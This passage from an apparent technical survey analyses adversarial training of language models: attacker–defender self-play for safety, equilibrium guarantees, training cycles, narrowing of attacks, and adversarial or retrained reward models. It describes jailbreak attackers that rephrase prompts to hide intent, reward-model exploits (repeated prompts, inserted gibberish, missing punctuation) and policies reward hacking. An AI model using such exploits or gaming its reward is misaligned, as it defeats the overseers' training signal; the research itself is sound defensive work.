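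The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the pair is at equilibrium and the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt. If the attacker sent that prompt every time, the defender would score −1. The attacker can't gain by changing strategy at equilibrium, so the defender must already be scoring −1. But the defender could then score 0 by refusing everything, so the pair is not at equilibrium.

This argument treats the answer to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually sample their answers. For a defender that samples, it shows only that the *expected* score on each prompt is at least 0. If the best available answer to a prompt scores $M$, the probability $p$ of an unsafe answer must satisfy

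$$-p+(1-p)M\ge 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\le\frac{M}{1+M}.$$

If no response to a prompt scores higher than a refusal, then $M=0$ and the defender is never unsafe on that prompt. When a helpful and harmless answer would score 1, an equilibrium defender could respond unsafely half the time, as long as the attacker never sends that prompt.

*MAGIC* closes this gap with a stricter kind of equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the defender must give a best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every answer the defender might sample then earns the highest score available for its prompt. If a refusal always scores higher than an unsafe answer, no sampled answer can be unsafe. The training runs meet this condition, because an unsafe answer scores −0.5 or −1.5, depending on the seed, and a refusal scores at least 0.5.

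The stronger conclusion depends on a stronger assumption, and the defender isn't trained on prompts that nobody sends. In principle, the KL penalty in Self-RedTeam would have a similar effect to the stricter definition. A penalised attacker gives some probability to every prompt that the reference model could write, so answering any of them badly lowers the defender's expected reward. But the reduction is tiny for a very rare prompt, and a defender that is only approximately at equilibrium could still answer it badly.

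### How much of the guarantee survives training

Training reaches an approximate equilibrium at best. If the duality gap is δ, the argument about refusals still gives an expected score of at least −δ on every prompt. On prompts where refusing is the best reply, the probability of an unsafe answer is at most δ, so a gap of 0.05 would allow up to one unsafe answer in twenty.

The duality gap depends on the best attack in all possible text, but the attacker in training finds only some attacks. By the end of training, the defender trained by Liu and colleagues gave harmless answers to its own attacker almost 100% of the time. On the adversarial prompts of WildJailbreak, a safety benchmark, 21% to 54% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the model, down from 68% to 99% before training. Liu and colleagues ran these tests without random sampling, so the answer to each prompt was fixed. A single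 failure therefore means an attacker could hold the defender to a payoff of −1, which makes the duality gap at least 1 if the training judge agrees with the verdict. The trained models are much safer than before, but far from the equilibrium in the theorem.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a mixture of checkpoints can be close to equilibrium even though each checkpoint always fails on one kind of prompt.

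The theorem is also sensitive to errors by the judge. Suppose that for one odd prompt the judge marks every answer as unsafe, even a refusal. The attacker can send this prompt every time, and the defender can do nothing about it, so the value of the game is −1. The defender can't score below −1 on any other prompt, so any behaviour on the other prompts is compatible with equilibrium, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything about them. The subgame-perfect version is more robust, because its proof treats each prompt separately and the error affects only that prompt.

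The theorem still holds if the judge makes the opposite error and passes a harmful answer as safe, but the attacker then gets no reward for finding such answers. Liu and colleagues have some evidence that their gains don't depend on one judge's quirks. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B with a different judge, it did better than the original version on 8 of 11 safety measures. With separate judges, the success rate of an automated attack that refines its prompts step by step fell from 31% to 19%. These checks cannot reveal mistakes that all the judges share.

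The extra rewards cause a subtler problem. The theorem's proof relies on a defender that refuses everything, but one of the rewards, read as a constraint, forbids refusing harmless requests. The proof therefore needs a change, although Liu and colleagues state that the theorem applies verbatim under this reading. It can instead use a defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely, as long as a safe answer always exists. The attacker must also now preserve the intent of its seeds, so the guarantee covers only the prompts it may write under these rules instead of all possible text.

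With finite bonuses, the attacker may have found a prompt that breaks the defender and still not use it. This happens when the attacker would lose more in bonuses by sending the prompt than it would gain from the attack.

The stricter equilibrium of *MAGIC* does not explain its better results. In its tests on Qwen2.5-7B, 70% of adversarial WildJailbreak prompts succeeded before training, 44% after Self-RedTeam and 20% after *MAGIC*'s training. But its attacker had also received supervised training beforehand, and the judge used in training also scored these tests. With a frozen attacker, the success rate was even lower, at 13%, but that defender complied with only 81% of the harmless requests in another test, compared with 95% for the full method. The learning attacker seems to have reduced needless refusals more than successful attacks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on a 14-billion-parameter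 model, however, self-play reduced the success rate of attacks on WildJailbreak from 51% with static attacks to 37%.

### Do the players have a reason to circle?

If the defender could store a separate answer for every prompt, and the score depended only on the prompt and the answer, there would be little reason for training to cycle. Once the defender had learned its replies, the attacker would face a fixed set of responses, as the leader does in Stackelberg learning. Two features of real training can still cause cycling.

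Hidden information can cause cycling. In Self-RedTeam, the reward for refusing depends on the judge's label for the rewritten prompt, which the defender can read. In MAGIC, it depends on whether the original seed was harmful, which the defender cannot see. Suppose the attacker can turn any seed into either of two phrasings that hide its intent, and the defender refuses the first phrasing but complies harmlessly with the second. The attacker then does best to use the first phrasing for harmless seeds and the second for harmful ones. The defender's best reply is to swap which phrasing it refuses, and then the attacker swaps too, as in matching pennies. This may matter little in practice, and nobody has measured how often the attacker writes prompts this ambiguous.

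A neural network doesn't store its answers separately, so an update that teaches the defender to resist one attack may weaken its resistance to another. An attacker could then return to a strategy it had abandoned. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

### Swings in attack success

Wallace and colleagues studied the training dynamics in smaller, controlled runs before they scaled up GPT-Red. The defender had to follow high-priority instructions while the attacker wrote a lower-priority message meant to make it break them. The attacker's success rate dipped repeatedly during training. Wallace and colleagues attribute each dip to the defender learning to resist the current strategy, and each recovery to the attacker finding a new one. Simple strategies appeared early, and stronger, more complex ones only later.

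We can't tell from dips in the attacker's payoff alone whether the players were making progress, because progress and cycling can produce the same curve. In the one-number game, the attacker's payoff against its current opponent rises and falls twice in every full cycle, although neither player improves.

Wallace and colleagues also ran cross-play, matching attackers saved at many points in training against defenders saved at many points. Later attackers were almost uniformly better, against both early and late defenders. In a closed cycle, an attacker's success rate against each saved defender could not keep rising, because it would return to its earlier value whenever the attacker returned to an earlier strategy. In the one-number game, any move that helps an attacker against a defender on one side of the equilibrium hurts it against a defender on the other side, so an attacker that only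 cycles cannot improve against every defender.

A short piece of a cycle could still look like progress. Let the defender start at $x=1$ and the attacker at $y=0$, with σ = 1 and very small steps. The payoff of the attacker saved at time $t$ against the defender saved at time $s$ is then

$$\cos(s)\,\sin(t).$$

During the first quarter turn, this rises with $t$ for every $s$, as in the cross-play result. But the attacker's payoff against its *current* opponent rises and falls only once in that time. Several dips would require several half turns, and later attackers would then do worse against the early defenders. So if the dips and the cross-play result come from runs of similar length, simple rotation can't explain both.

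The defenders' resistance to attacks held out from training also rose roughly steadily, and it rose faster and further than when they trained against frozen attackers. These results don't show that the players were converging, because the attackers were still getting stronger and matches between saved models test only attacks that at least one of those models has found.

*MAGIC* reports a similar test on 320 harmful prompts. The attacker improved early in training, the defender adapted quickly, and further progress then became harder and harder for the attacker. The paper interprets this as the game stabilising and reaching an equilibrium, but the attacker could also have stalled for lack of training signal while better attacks were still available. It learns by comparing four attempts at the same seed, so if all four fail equally, it learns nothing about what works. With a success rate of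 2%, all four would fail 92% of the time. The attacker would still have something to learn from in those cases, because it also earns rewards for format and refusals.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also found swings that fade. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a 7-billion-parameter defender. When both started untrained, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so they first trained the attacker alone. The attacker then began ahead, the defender caught up, and the rewards of both fluctuated before levelling off after about 500 steps.

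They also varied how many steps each player took per turn. In the one-number game, $N$ steps in a row against a frozen opponent equal one step $N$ times as large. Taking turns therefore keeps the players on a closed orbit only while $N\eta\sigma$ is below 2, so long turns can be unstable even if single steps are small. On a standard benchmark, 4.9% of attacks succeeded against the finished defender when turns lasted ten steps, and 6.0% succeeded when turns lasted one step. The standard deviations across three runs were 1.2 and 1.8 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The runs also lasted only 300 steps, too few to reveal an instability that takes longer to build up.

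### Freezing one player at a time

We can see what each learner contributes by stopping one of them. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) did this in *CODEL* for agents that use tools and may encounter malicious instructions in the material they read. Their attacker is a tree search with no trainable weights. It tries attack methods, records which ones succeed, and uses a language model to generate new variants. The defender trains on the attacks the search finds.

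| Who learns | Attack success at the start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% in the last of ten rounds |
| Defender only | 40.4% | 4.5% within three rounds, then 0% |
| Attacker only | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The defender trained against a fixed set of attacks learned to beat them almost at once, but in the final evaluation 9.7% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 4.2% against the defender trained against a learning attacker. The slower decline in the first row therefore reflects a harder opponent. That row shows no sustained cycle, but each figure compares only the attacker and defender from the same round, so an old weakness could have reappeared without affecting the figures.

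The search also ranks methods partly by their success rate over all rounds, including those against older defenders, so old results continue to affect the ranking. A method that succeeded in its first 20 attempts would still have a 50% success rate after failing the next 20. This resembles the running totals that make optimistic multiplicative weights slow, although the search reduces the effect by also favouring methods it has rarely tried.

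### Why attacks become alike

When the defender is frozen, the attacker's best strategy is usually to rely on a narrow set of attacks. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. When they trained only the attacker, a single tactic accounted for 86.3% of its attacks. In self-play, where the defender also learns, no tactic exceeded 30%, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6, compared with 1.9 when only the attacker was trained. A measure of variety based on the attacks' meaning was also 17.8% higher in self-play. Training the defender too therefore seems to keep attacks varied.

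The effect may be only a delay. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attackers for 24 iterations against a frozen defender, against a learning defender, and against a learning defender with the attacker's step size halved. In each iteration the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for success. Tava measured diversity as the average distance in meaning between attacks written for the same request, relative to the untrained attacker. For all three runs, the table gives success rates against the untrained defender.

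| Defender | Diversity, iteration 12 | Diversity, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Learning | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Learning, attacker's step size halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

At iteration 12 the learning defender seems to have preserved most of the diversity, but by iteration 24 the first two runs had nearly converged. Each row is a single run, and chance plays a large part early on. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their diversity differed by 0.16 at that point. Three earlier runs with a learning defender had diversity of 0.70 to 0.76 at iteration 12, so 0.891 was unusually high. The frozen run was well below all of them.

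The learning defender was also weak. Each of its updates took only about 12 optimiser steps. Late in training, 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against the current version, and 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Tava's result therefore shows that co-training with a weak defender delays the narrowing of attacks but doesn't prevent it. A defender that blocked the most common attack pattern might delay it longer or prevent it.

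Tava traces the narrowing mainly to the reward. From the first iteration, successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general, and an attack that resembled an earlier success was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one that resembled an earlier failure. This held whether or not the defender had just changed. Training makes attacks like the successful ones more common, and nothing in the reward favours variety.

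The closed-form solution of RLHF shows how strong this pressure is. If one pattern succeeds 10 percentage points more often than another, the best policy against a fixed defender multiplies its relative odds by $e^{0.1/\tau}$. Tava used τ = 0.005, which gives $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. Even τ = 0.04 would give a factor of 12. Tava also rescaled the rewards within each group, which makes the pressure stronger. We would therefore expect an attacker that converges successfully against a frozen defender to narrow, even without any instability.

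Self-RedTeam differs from Tava's set-up in several ways that could explain why its attacks were more varied. Its defender won most rounds by the end, so old tactics stopped working. Its attacker was rewarded for keeping the seed's intent, and the runs stopped after 200 steps. A learning defender was not enough by itself to produce variety. Without private reasoning, self-play produced the least varied attacks in Liu and colleagues' comparison, below even the attacker that trained alone.

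Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that attacks narrowed during co-training. They tried rewarding randomness in the choice of words, which helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another method kept the word choice random but left the dominant strategy unchanged, since an attacker can express one strategy in many ways. The researchers suspect that the narrow attacks left the defender vulnerable to other kinds of attack. The defender failed against 4.7% of the attacks in one standard benchmark, but against 24% of those in a collection of older, differently styled attacks.

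### Training against several opponents

An attacker that faces several defenders with different weaknesses is less likely to settle on one pattern. In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues often saw the attacker collapse onto a narrow class of strategies. They then trained one attacker against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks that succeeded on each defender against the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had learned to find each defender's particular weakness. Because the defenders were frozen, the variety can't have come from their adapting to the attacker.

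Developers can build such a pool from earlier versions of the opponent. An attacker that trains against old defenders keeps practising attacks that no longer work on the newest one, and a defender that trains against old attackers is less likely to reopen a weakness it has fixed. If a defender fails at most 1% of the time against an even mix of nine attackers, it fails at most 9% of the time against any one of them. Training only against the latest attacker puts no such limit on how often the defender fails against the others.

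However, a pool does not always stop cycling. If both players in the one-number game take gradient steps of 0.1 against the average of all the opponent's past positions, with σ = 1, then after 100 steps they are about 14 times as far from equilibrium as at the start, compared with 1.6 times for plain simultaneous steps. The average lags behind the opponent's current position, which strengthens the outward spiral. The averaged opponent in Nash-EMA can destabilise training for the same reason.

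GPT-Red avoids part of this problem because the attacker can test attacks on its current defender and revise them before submitting one. This lets it adapt to each defender instead of looking for one compromise that works against the average. When the defenders are frozen, the pool is also a fixed target, so there is no second learner to cycle with.

The final version of GPT-Red was trained against earlier OpenAI models, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a later test on scenarios held out from training, fewer than 4% of its attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6, the model it had helped to train, even though it could query that model repeatedly. The test was demanding, but a new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 itself would come closer to the best reply that an equilibrium guarantee requires.

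Large pools also slow the response to a new strategy. With 100 opponents in equal shares, only 1% of training is against the newest one. Old opponents are most useful when cross-play shows that a learner has become worse against some of them. In Wallace and colleagues' smaller runs, later attackers were better against almost every saved defender, so a pool would have helped those attackers mainly by making their attacks more varied.

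## Reward models that change against the policy

The second learner can also be the reward model. Researchers call several kinds of reward model adversarial, and the risk of cycling varies considerably among them. Some are *discriminators*, trained to distinguish the policy's answers from expert answers. Others are *worst-case* rewards, the most pessimistic scores that still fit the comparison data. Developers *retrain* a third kind in rounds on answers that earlier versions scored wrongly.

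### A reward model that learns to recognise the policy

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* trains the reward model to score expert answers above the policy's. This most resembles a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, whose discriminator also maximises a difference between average scores, but whose scores may not change too steeply between similar inputs. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* has no such limit, and instead requires the reward model to stay consistent with human comparisons and the policy to stay near the reference policy.

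*Which Training Methods for GANs Do Actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces a generative adversarial network to one parameter per player. In terms of preference training, every expert answer is the number 0, the policy always answers with the number $x$, and the reward model scores any answer $z$ as $yz$. The policy's score minus the experts' score is then $xy$. The policy is trained to raise this difference and the reward model to lower it, so this is the one-number game with σ = 1.

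The policy and the reward model therefore circle the equilibrium. While the policy outputs a number above 0, the reward model learns to score lower numbers higher. It still does so when the policy reaches 0, so the policy overshoots. The logistic loss of the original generative adversarial networks halves σ near the equilibrium, which slows the rotation but doesn't stop it.

A gradient penalty does stop the cycling. It adds $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}y^2$ to the reward model's loss, which is proportional to the squared slope of the model's scores. The calculation is the same as for a penalty on the policy alone, so simultaneous steps of size η converge when η < γ. The gradient penalty does not move the equilibrium, because the scores are flat there and the penalty is zero, whereas a KL penalty usually does. Mescheder and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, such gradient penalties also make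 more general networks converge if training starts close enough to equilibrium.

This remedy is harder to apply to text, because a response consists of discrete tokens and its score has no slope with respect to them. Developers could penalise the slope with respect to the tokens' numerical embeddings, but *Adversarial Preference Optimization* relies on human comparisons instead. In the one-parameter game, the comparisons act like a penalty $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}(y-m)^2$, where $m$ is the slope that fits them best. This penalty damps the rotation just as well but moves the equilibrium to $x=\gamma m$. If people prefer larger numbers than the experts give, the policy settles above the expert answers.

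### When each player trains for a whole round

The one-parameter example assumes small steps, but *Adversarial Preference Optimization* alternates whole epochs. In practice, its reward model minimises the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of one expert answer and one policy answer. If it fitted such pairs perfectly and ignored the human comparisons, its scores would be

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

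where $\pi_E$ is the distribution of expert answers and $c(x)$ doesn't affect the policy. A response scores highly if experts give it more often than the policy does. The policy's best reply under a KL penalty is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\tau}.$$

With two possible responses, each round multiplies the difference between the policy's log-odds and their equilibrium value by −1/τ, so the policy jumps from one side of the equilibrium to the other. The jumps grow if τ is below 1. For example, suppose the reference policy gives the first response half the time, experts give it 80% of the time, and τ = 0.1. After one round, the policy gives the first response more than 99.99% of the time, and after the next round it almost never gives it.

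The human comparisons reduce this overshoot. If the experts and the comparisons both split evenly between the two responses, the factor near equilibrium becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\tau(1+2b)},$$

where $b$ is the weight on the comparisons. At τ = 0.1, $b$ must exceed 4.5 for the players to converge. The researchers also found that they needed a larger weight, although their reason was overfitting to a small set of expert answers.

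Stopping the policy's training early in each round also helps the players converge. Even without human comparisons, they converge if the policy moves less than 2τ/(1+τ) of the way to its best reply in each round (18% at τ = 0.1). In the experiments, the policy trained for only one epoch per round, and its step size fell by more than 80% from the first round to the third.

These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models and treated GPT-4's answers as the expert answers. In the three-round runs, the policy trained by rejection sampling, or fine-tuning on the highest-scoring of four sampled responses. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with held-out human judgments, along with its calibration error, which is the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies.

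| Reward model | Agreement by round | Calibration error by round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no adversarial training | 63.0% | 0.019 |
| Adversarial, without human comparisons | 56.6% | 0.167 |
| Adversarial, plain difference of scores as the loss | 63.9% | 0.067 |
| Adversarial, retrained from scratch each round | 66.7%, 67.1%, 67.6% | 0.033, 0.025, 0.031 |
| Adversarial, continued from the previous round | 64.2%, 63.6%, 64.2% | 0.057, 0.087, 0.093 |

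Without human comparisons, the reward model did worse than the ordinary one, presumably because recognising GPT-4's answers is different from recognising better answers. The researchers judged it too poor to use for training a policy.

The reward model that continued training from the previous round produced the best policy in round two but failed in round three. Its high calibration error suggests overfitting rather than overshooting. The theory suggests that overshooting should be worse for the version retrained from scratch, which responds more fully to the latest policy in each round, yet that version kept extending its lead over ordinary rejection sampling. Three rounds are also too few to show a slow rotation.

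### Stabilising a discriminator for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a discriminator on worked solutions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the behaviour of experts. In this paper, the discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that a solution is good, and the policy's reward is $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$. The discriminator trains alone for 250 steps, and then the discriminator and the policy both train for 400 steps.

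To keep this training stable, Fanconi and colleagues take three discriminator steps for every policy step, train the discriminator on a replay buffer of the 50 most recent batches, and clip the rewards to a fixed range.

The one-parameter game suggests that the extra discriminator steps don't create stability by themselves. Without a penalty, the players stay on a closed orbit, as they do when they alternate single steps. With a gradient penalty, the orbit shrinks about three times as fast per policy step when the discriminator takes three steps instead of one.

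The replay buffer reduces noise and makes the discriminator less likely to forget old mistakes, but it also makes the discriminator respond to the policy as it was, on average, about 25 batches ago. In the one-parameter game with small steps, the gradient penalty must therefore be about 25 times the minimum for simultaneous updates without a buffer.

Clipping was the only one of the three measures that Fanconi and colleagues tested separately, and it made little difference. A 3-billion-parameter model solved 58% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, without clipping and 52% to 58% under five clipping ranges.

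The choice of labels mattered far more. Another 3-billion-parameter model solved 31% of the problems when the discriminator only separated expert solutions from the policy's, and 56% when policy solutions with the same final answer as the expert's also counted as good. This change probably made the discriminator reward correctness instead of writing style, as the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

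The new labels also remove the main cause of cycling. Labels based on who wrote a solution make the ideal reward change whenever the policy does. Because the new labels depend on the final answer instead, a given solution keeps its label throughout training, and an ideal discriminator would give the policy a fixed target. The policy can still exploit a real discriminator's mistakes, but this is ordinary reward hacking rather than cycling.

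The failures in these experiments look more like reward hacking than rotation. The discriminator can judge a solution once at the end, every 15 tokens, or at every token. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8%, 78.8% and 38.4% of problems under these three settings, compared with 70.1% after supervised training on the expert solutions. With denser rewards, the learned reward more often rose without a lasting gain in test accuracy. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to errors in judging individual tokens, which make the reward noisier.

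We can't tell from the final scores whether a run cycled, because the researchers checked each run every 100 steps and kept the best checkpoint. The discriminator's accuracy is also hard to interpret. It should be 50% at equilibrium, where the policy's answers are indistinguishable from the experts'. But in the one-parameter game, the discriminator also gives all answers the same score twice per cycle, exactly when the policy is furthest from the expert answers. Fanconi and colleagues likewise treat 50% as a good sign only if test accuracy is rising.

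### A worst-case reward with no second learner

Some games against a reward model can be solved on paper before training starts. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, begin with the problem that a finite set of comparisons leaves the rewards of many responses uncertain. Their adversary chooses a reward function that fits the data well but gives the policy a low score:

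$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r(x,y)]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal{L}_R(r).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_R$ is the usual loss for fitting a reward model to comparisons, and α sets how pessimistic the adversary is. The baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is needed because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. In the experiments, $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the distribution of preferred responses in the data.

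To solve the game, first swap the order, so that the reward function is chosen before the policy. The policy's best reply to a given $r$ is then the familiar solution of the RLHF objective, and its reward minus the KL penalty averages $\tau\log Z(x)$. Next, write the reward in terms of that best reply, as in DPO:

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x).$$

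When we substitute this into the objective, the terms with $Z(x)$ cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains is

$$\min_\pi\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\tau\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

This method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), is therefore DPO plus a loss for imitating the baseline responses. The closed form solves the policy's problem, which leaves the adversary's minimisation over reward functions, each represented by its best policy. A single network performs this search, so there are no longer two learners that could cycle around each other. In theory, with exact gradients and small enough steps, the loss falls at every step until training reaches a stationary point, so the network can't return to an earlier position.

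The swap requires the set of possible reward functions to be compact. For every mixture of two reward functions in the set, the set must also contain a single function that serves the adversary at least as well, whatever the policy. Linear reward models with bounded weights meet these conditions, but neural networks of a fixed size may not. If they aren't met, RPO is still a single minimisation, but its solution may not be the best policy against the worst-case reward.

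Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and in the only comparison, A is preferred to B. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy never gives B, however it divides the rest between A and C, so the policy could give C, the worst response, half the time. RPO adds an imitation loss, which makes the policy always give A when A is the baseline response.

The guarantee applies to the policy that solves the objective, not to an average over training. That policy's reward falls short of a competing policy's by at most order $1/\sqrt N$ after $N$ comparisons, provided the data cover the responses the competing policy would give. The constant includes a factor of $(1+e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. This factor is about 22,000 for $R=5$, so the bound only becomes informative with many millions of comparisons. In experiments with two 7-billion-parameter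 chat models, RPO limited the drop in the probability of preferred responses that DPO often causes, and did better than DPO on two standard chat benchmarks.

### Retraining on answers that fool the reward model

Developers can also use an attacker to find a reward model's mistakes, which they then correct. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Adv-RM. They train an attacker to write responses that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. From the most extreme cases they build about 1,000 comparisons, each with an ordinary response marked as preferred and the attack marked as rejected. They train a new reward model from scratch on the original data plus these comparisons, then attack the new model.

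The attacks worked on large public reward models. The attacker found a response that human judges considered worse but the reward model scored higher in 100% of cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-3.1-Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 gave high scores to responses without punctuation.

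In the retraining experiments, which used 8-billion-parameter reward models, the attack stopped succeeding after two rounds. An ordinary RLHF run against the resulting reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as a run against a conventional reward model. The whole procedure took about three times as much computation as standard RLHF.

In theory, rotation is less likely here than with a discriminator. The reward model is retrained to predict human judgments, and one that predicted them perfectly would not need to change when the policy did. But training can still cycle if the reward model forgets earlier corrections. Suppose it overrates two kinds of bad response, A and B, unless its latest training data include them. If each new reward model is trained only on the latest attacks, the attacker can use A, then B, then A again. If the data accumulate, both weaknesses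 stay fixed after two rounds. Bukharin and colleagues accumulate the data and report no return of an old weakness, though two rounds would barely be enough to see one.

The reward model may still have weaknesses at their stopping point, because the attack only finds responses on which two reward models disagree and misses any that both overrate. Adding about 1,000 of these attacks worked best, and adding more made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to each other.

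Experiments with other attacks confirm that a reward model trained to resist one attack can remain vulnerable to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used up to 512 rounds of edits to try to make a 3-billion-parameter reward model score rejected responses above preferred ones. Training against HotFlip, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace, cut that attack's success rate from 95% to 68%. The same training lowered the success rate only from 99% to 97% when another language model proposed the replacements, although successful attacks needed more edits.

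A combination of four kinds of adversarial training gave the broadest protection and improved RLHF. With τ = 0.02, a language model judge preferred the policy trained on the more robust 8-billion-parameter reward model in 46% of comparisons and the one trained on the ordinary reward model in 40%. With τ = 0.01, the figures were 46% and 43%. The policies trained on robust reward models also tended to stay closer to the reference policy.

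This kind of training has no second learner to cycle with the first. Tamber and colleagues compute each training attack from scratch in a single step, so the attacker keeps nothing from earlier steps. The reward model then stays fixed while the policy trains.

### Overoptimisation across rounds of RLHF

In iterated RLHF, the policy itself finds the reward model's mistakes, and after each round the developer trains a new reward model on comparisons of the policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ask in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* whether this retraining stops the policy from exploiting mistakes, postpones the exploitation, or produces a cycle in which the policy exploits a different mistake each time.

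They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human judges, so they could measure the policy's true score. The KL penalty was almost absent, at τ = 0.0001. At that weight, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one response relative to another by about 22,000 when its reward is 0.001 higher, so in practice the length of training determined how far the policy moved.

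In the first round, the true score collapsed once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score no longer collapsed in any of the runs that restarted the policy from its original weights each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the reward model's scores and the true scores remained.

Training the reward model on the comparisons from every round worked best, as expected from the example with two weaknesses. But using only the latest comparisons also clearly improved on the first round, and the policy didn't return to its old mistakes as it does in the example. The example assumes that each new reward model completely forgets the earlier comparisons, but a new reward model can learn something general about bad responses from each set. With small models, averaging the scores or weights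 of old and new reward models did no better than using the latest one.

Restarting the policy also mattered. When each round continued from the last policy, training overoptimised again in the second round. The mean true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, so it declined without recovering rather than cycling. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's responses (entropy collapse), which left later rounds with little to learn from.

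The evidence against a cycle is stronger here than in the games between competing responses, where a policy could keep winning against a fixed opponent while it circled. The true score is what the developer wants to maximise, and a policy that returned to an earlier position would also return to its earlier score. The steady rise over the first three rounds therefore rules out a closed cycle in that period, at least on average. Wolf and colleagues averaged most results over eight random seeds, so cycles at different stages in different runs could still have cancelled out in the average.

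### Updating the reward model at every step

A developer can also retrain the reward model continuously. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to solve mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that compares the policy's solutions with a reference answer. After each policy update, the reward model trains on pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution. The correct solution comes from the policy, and a rule-based checker confirms its answer. Another language model produces the incorrect solution by rewriting the correct one to end in a wrong answer.

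The checker is suited to this because it rarely accepts a wrong answer. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. Because it rejects so many correct solutions, the rejected ones would make poor negative examples, so Hong and colleagues generate their own.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks for this method, for training on the checker's verdicts alone, and for training on the same reward model held fixed.

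| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(The paper prints 38.9% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores it lists average 29.2%.)

With the fixed reward model, Qwen's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from about 58% to below 52% near step 120 and ended at 30%. Its training reward jumped almost to the maximum of 1 as accuracy dropped, a clear sign of reward hacking. With the updated reward model, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and test accuracy kept rising. The reward model's own accuracy stayed near 89.7% throughout, fluctuating by less than half a percentage point.

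Neither the curves nor the theory suggests rotation. The reward model learns to separate correct from incorrect solutions, and an ideal one would do so whatever the policy was. The game is not zero-sum, because the reward model's training objective doesn't favor low scores for the policy, and its training pairs never include the policy's own wrong answers.

That makes it less obvious why the updates prevented reward hacking. Hong and colleagues argue that the reward model closes loopholes as the policy changes, but it never trains on the responses that exploit them. The updates may have worked because each incorrect solution is a rewritten version of a correct one. Both are then in the policy's current style, so the reward model has to distinguish them by their mathematics. The extra training data may also have helped, whatever its source. A run that updated the reward model just as often,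 but only with solutions from the initial policy, would show whether the solutions need to come from the current policy.

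## Telling cycling apart from other training failures

A reward curve that keeps rising and falling can come from two learners circling an equilibrium, or from a single learner with noisy gradients or a badly designed reward. Cycling also leaves more specific signs, but detecting most of them requires measurements that ordinary training logs don't contain.

### Signs that follow from the theory

In the one-number game, let the policy $x$ take steps of size $\eta_1$ and the adversary $y$ steps of size $\eta_2$. If both steps are small, the players follow

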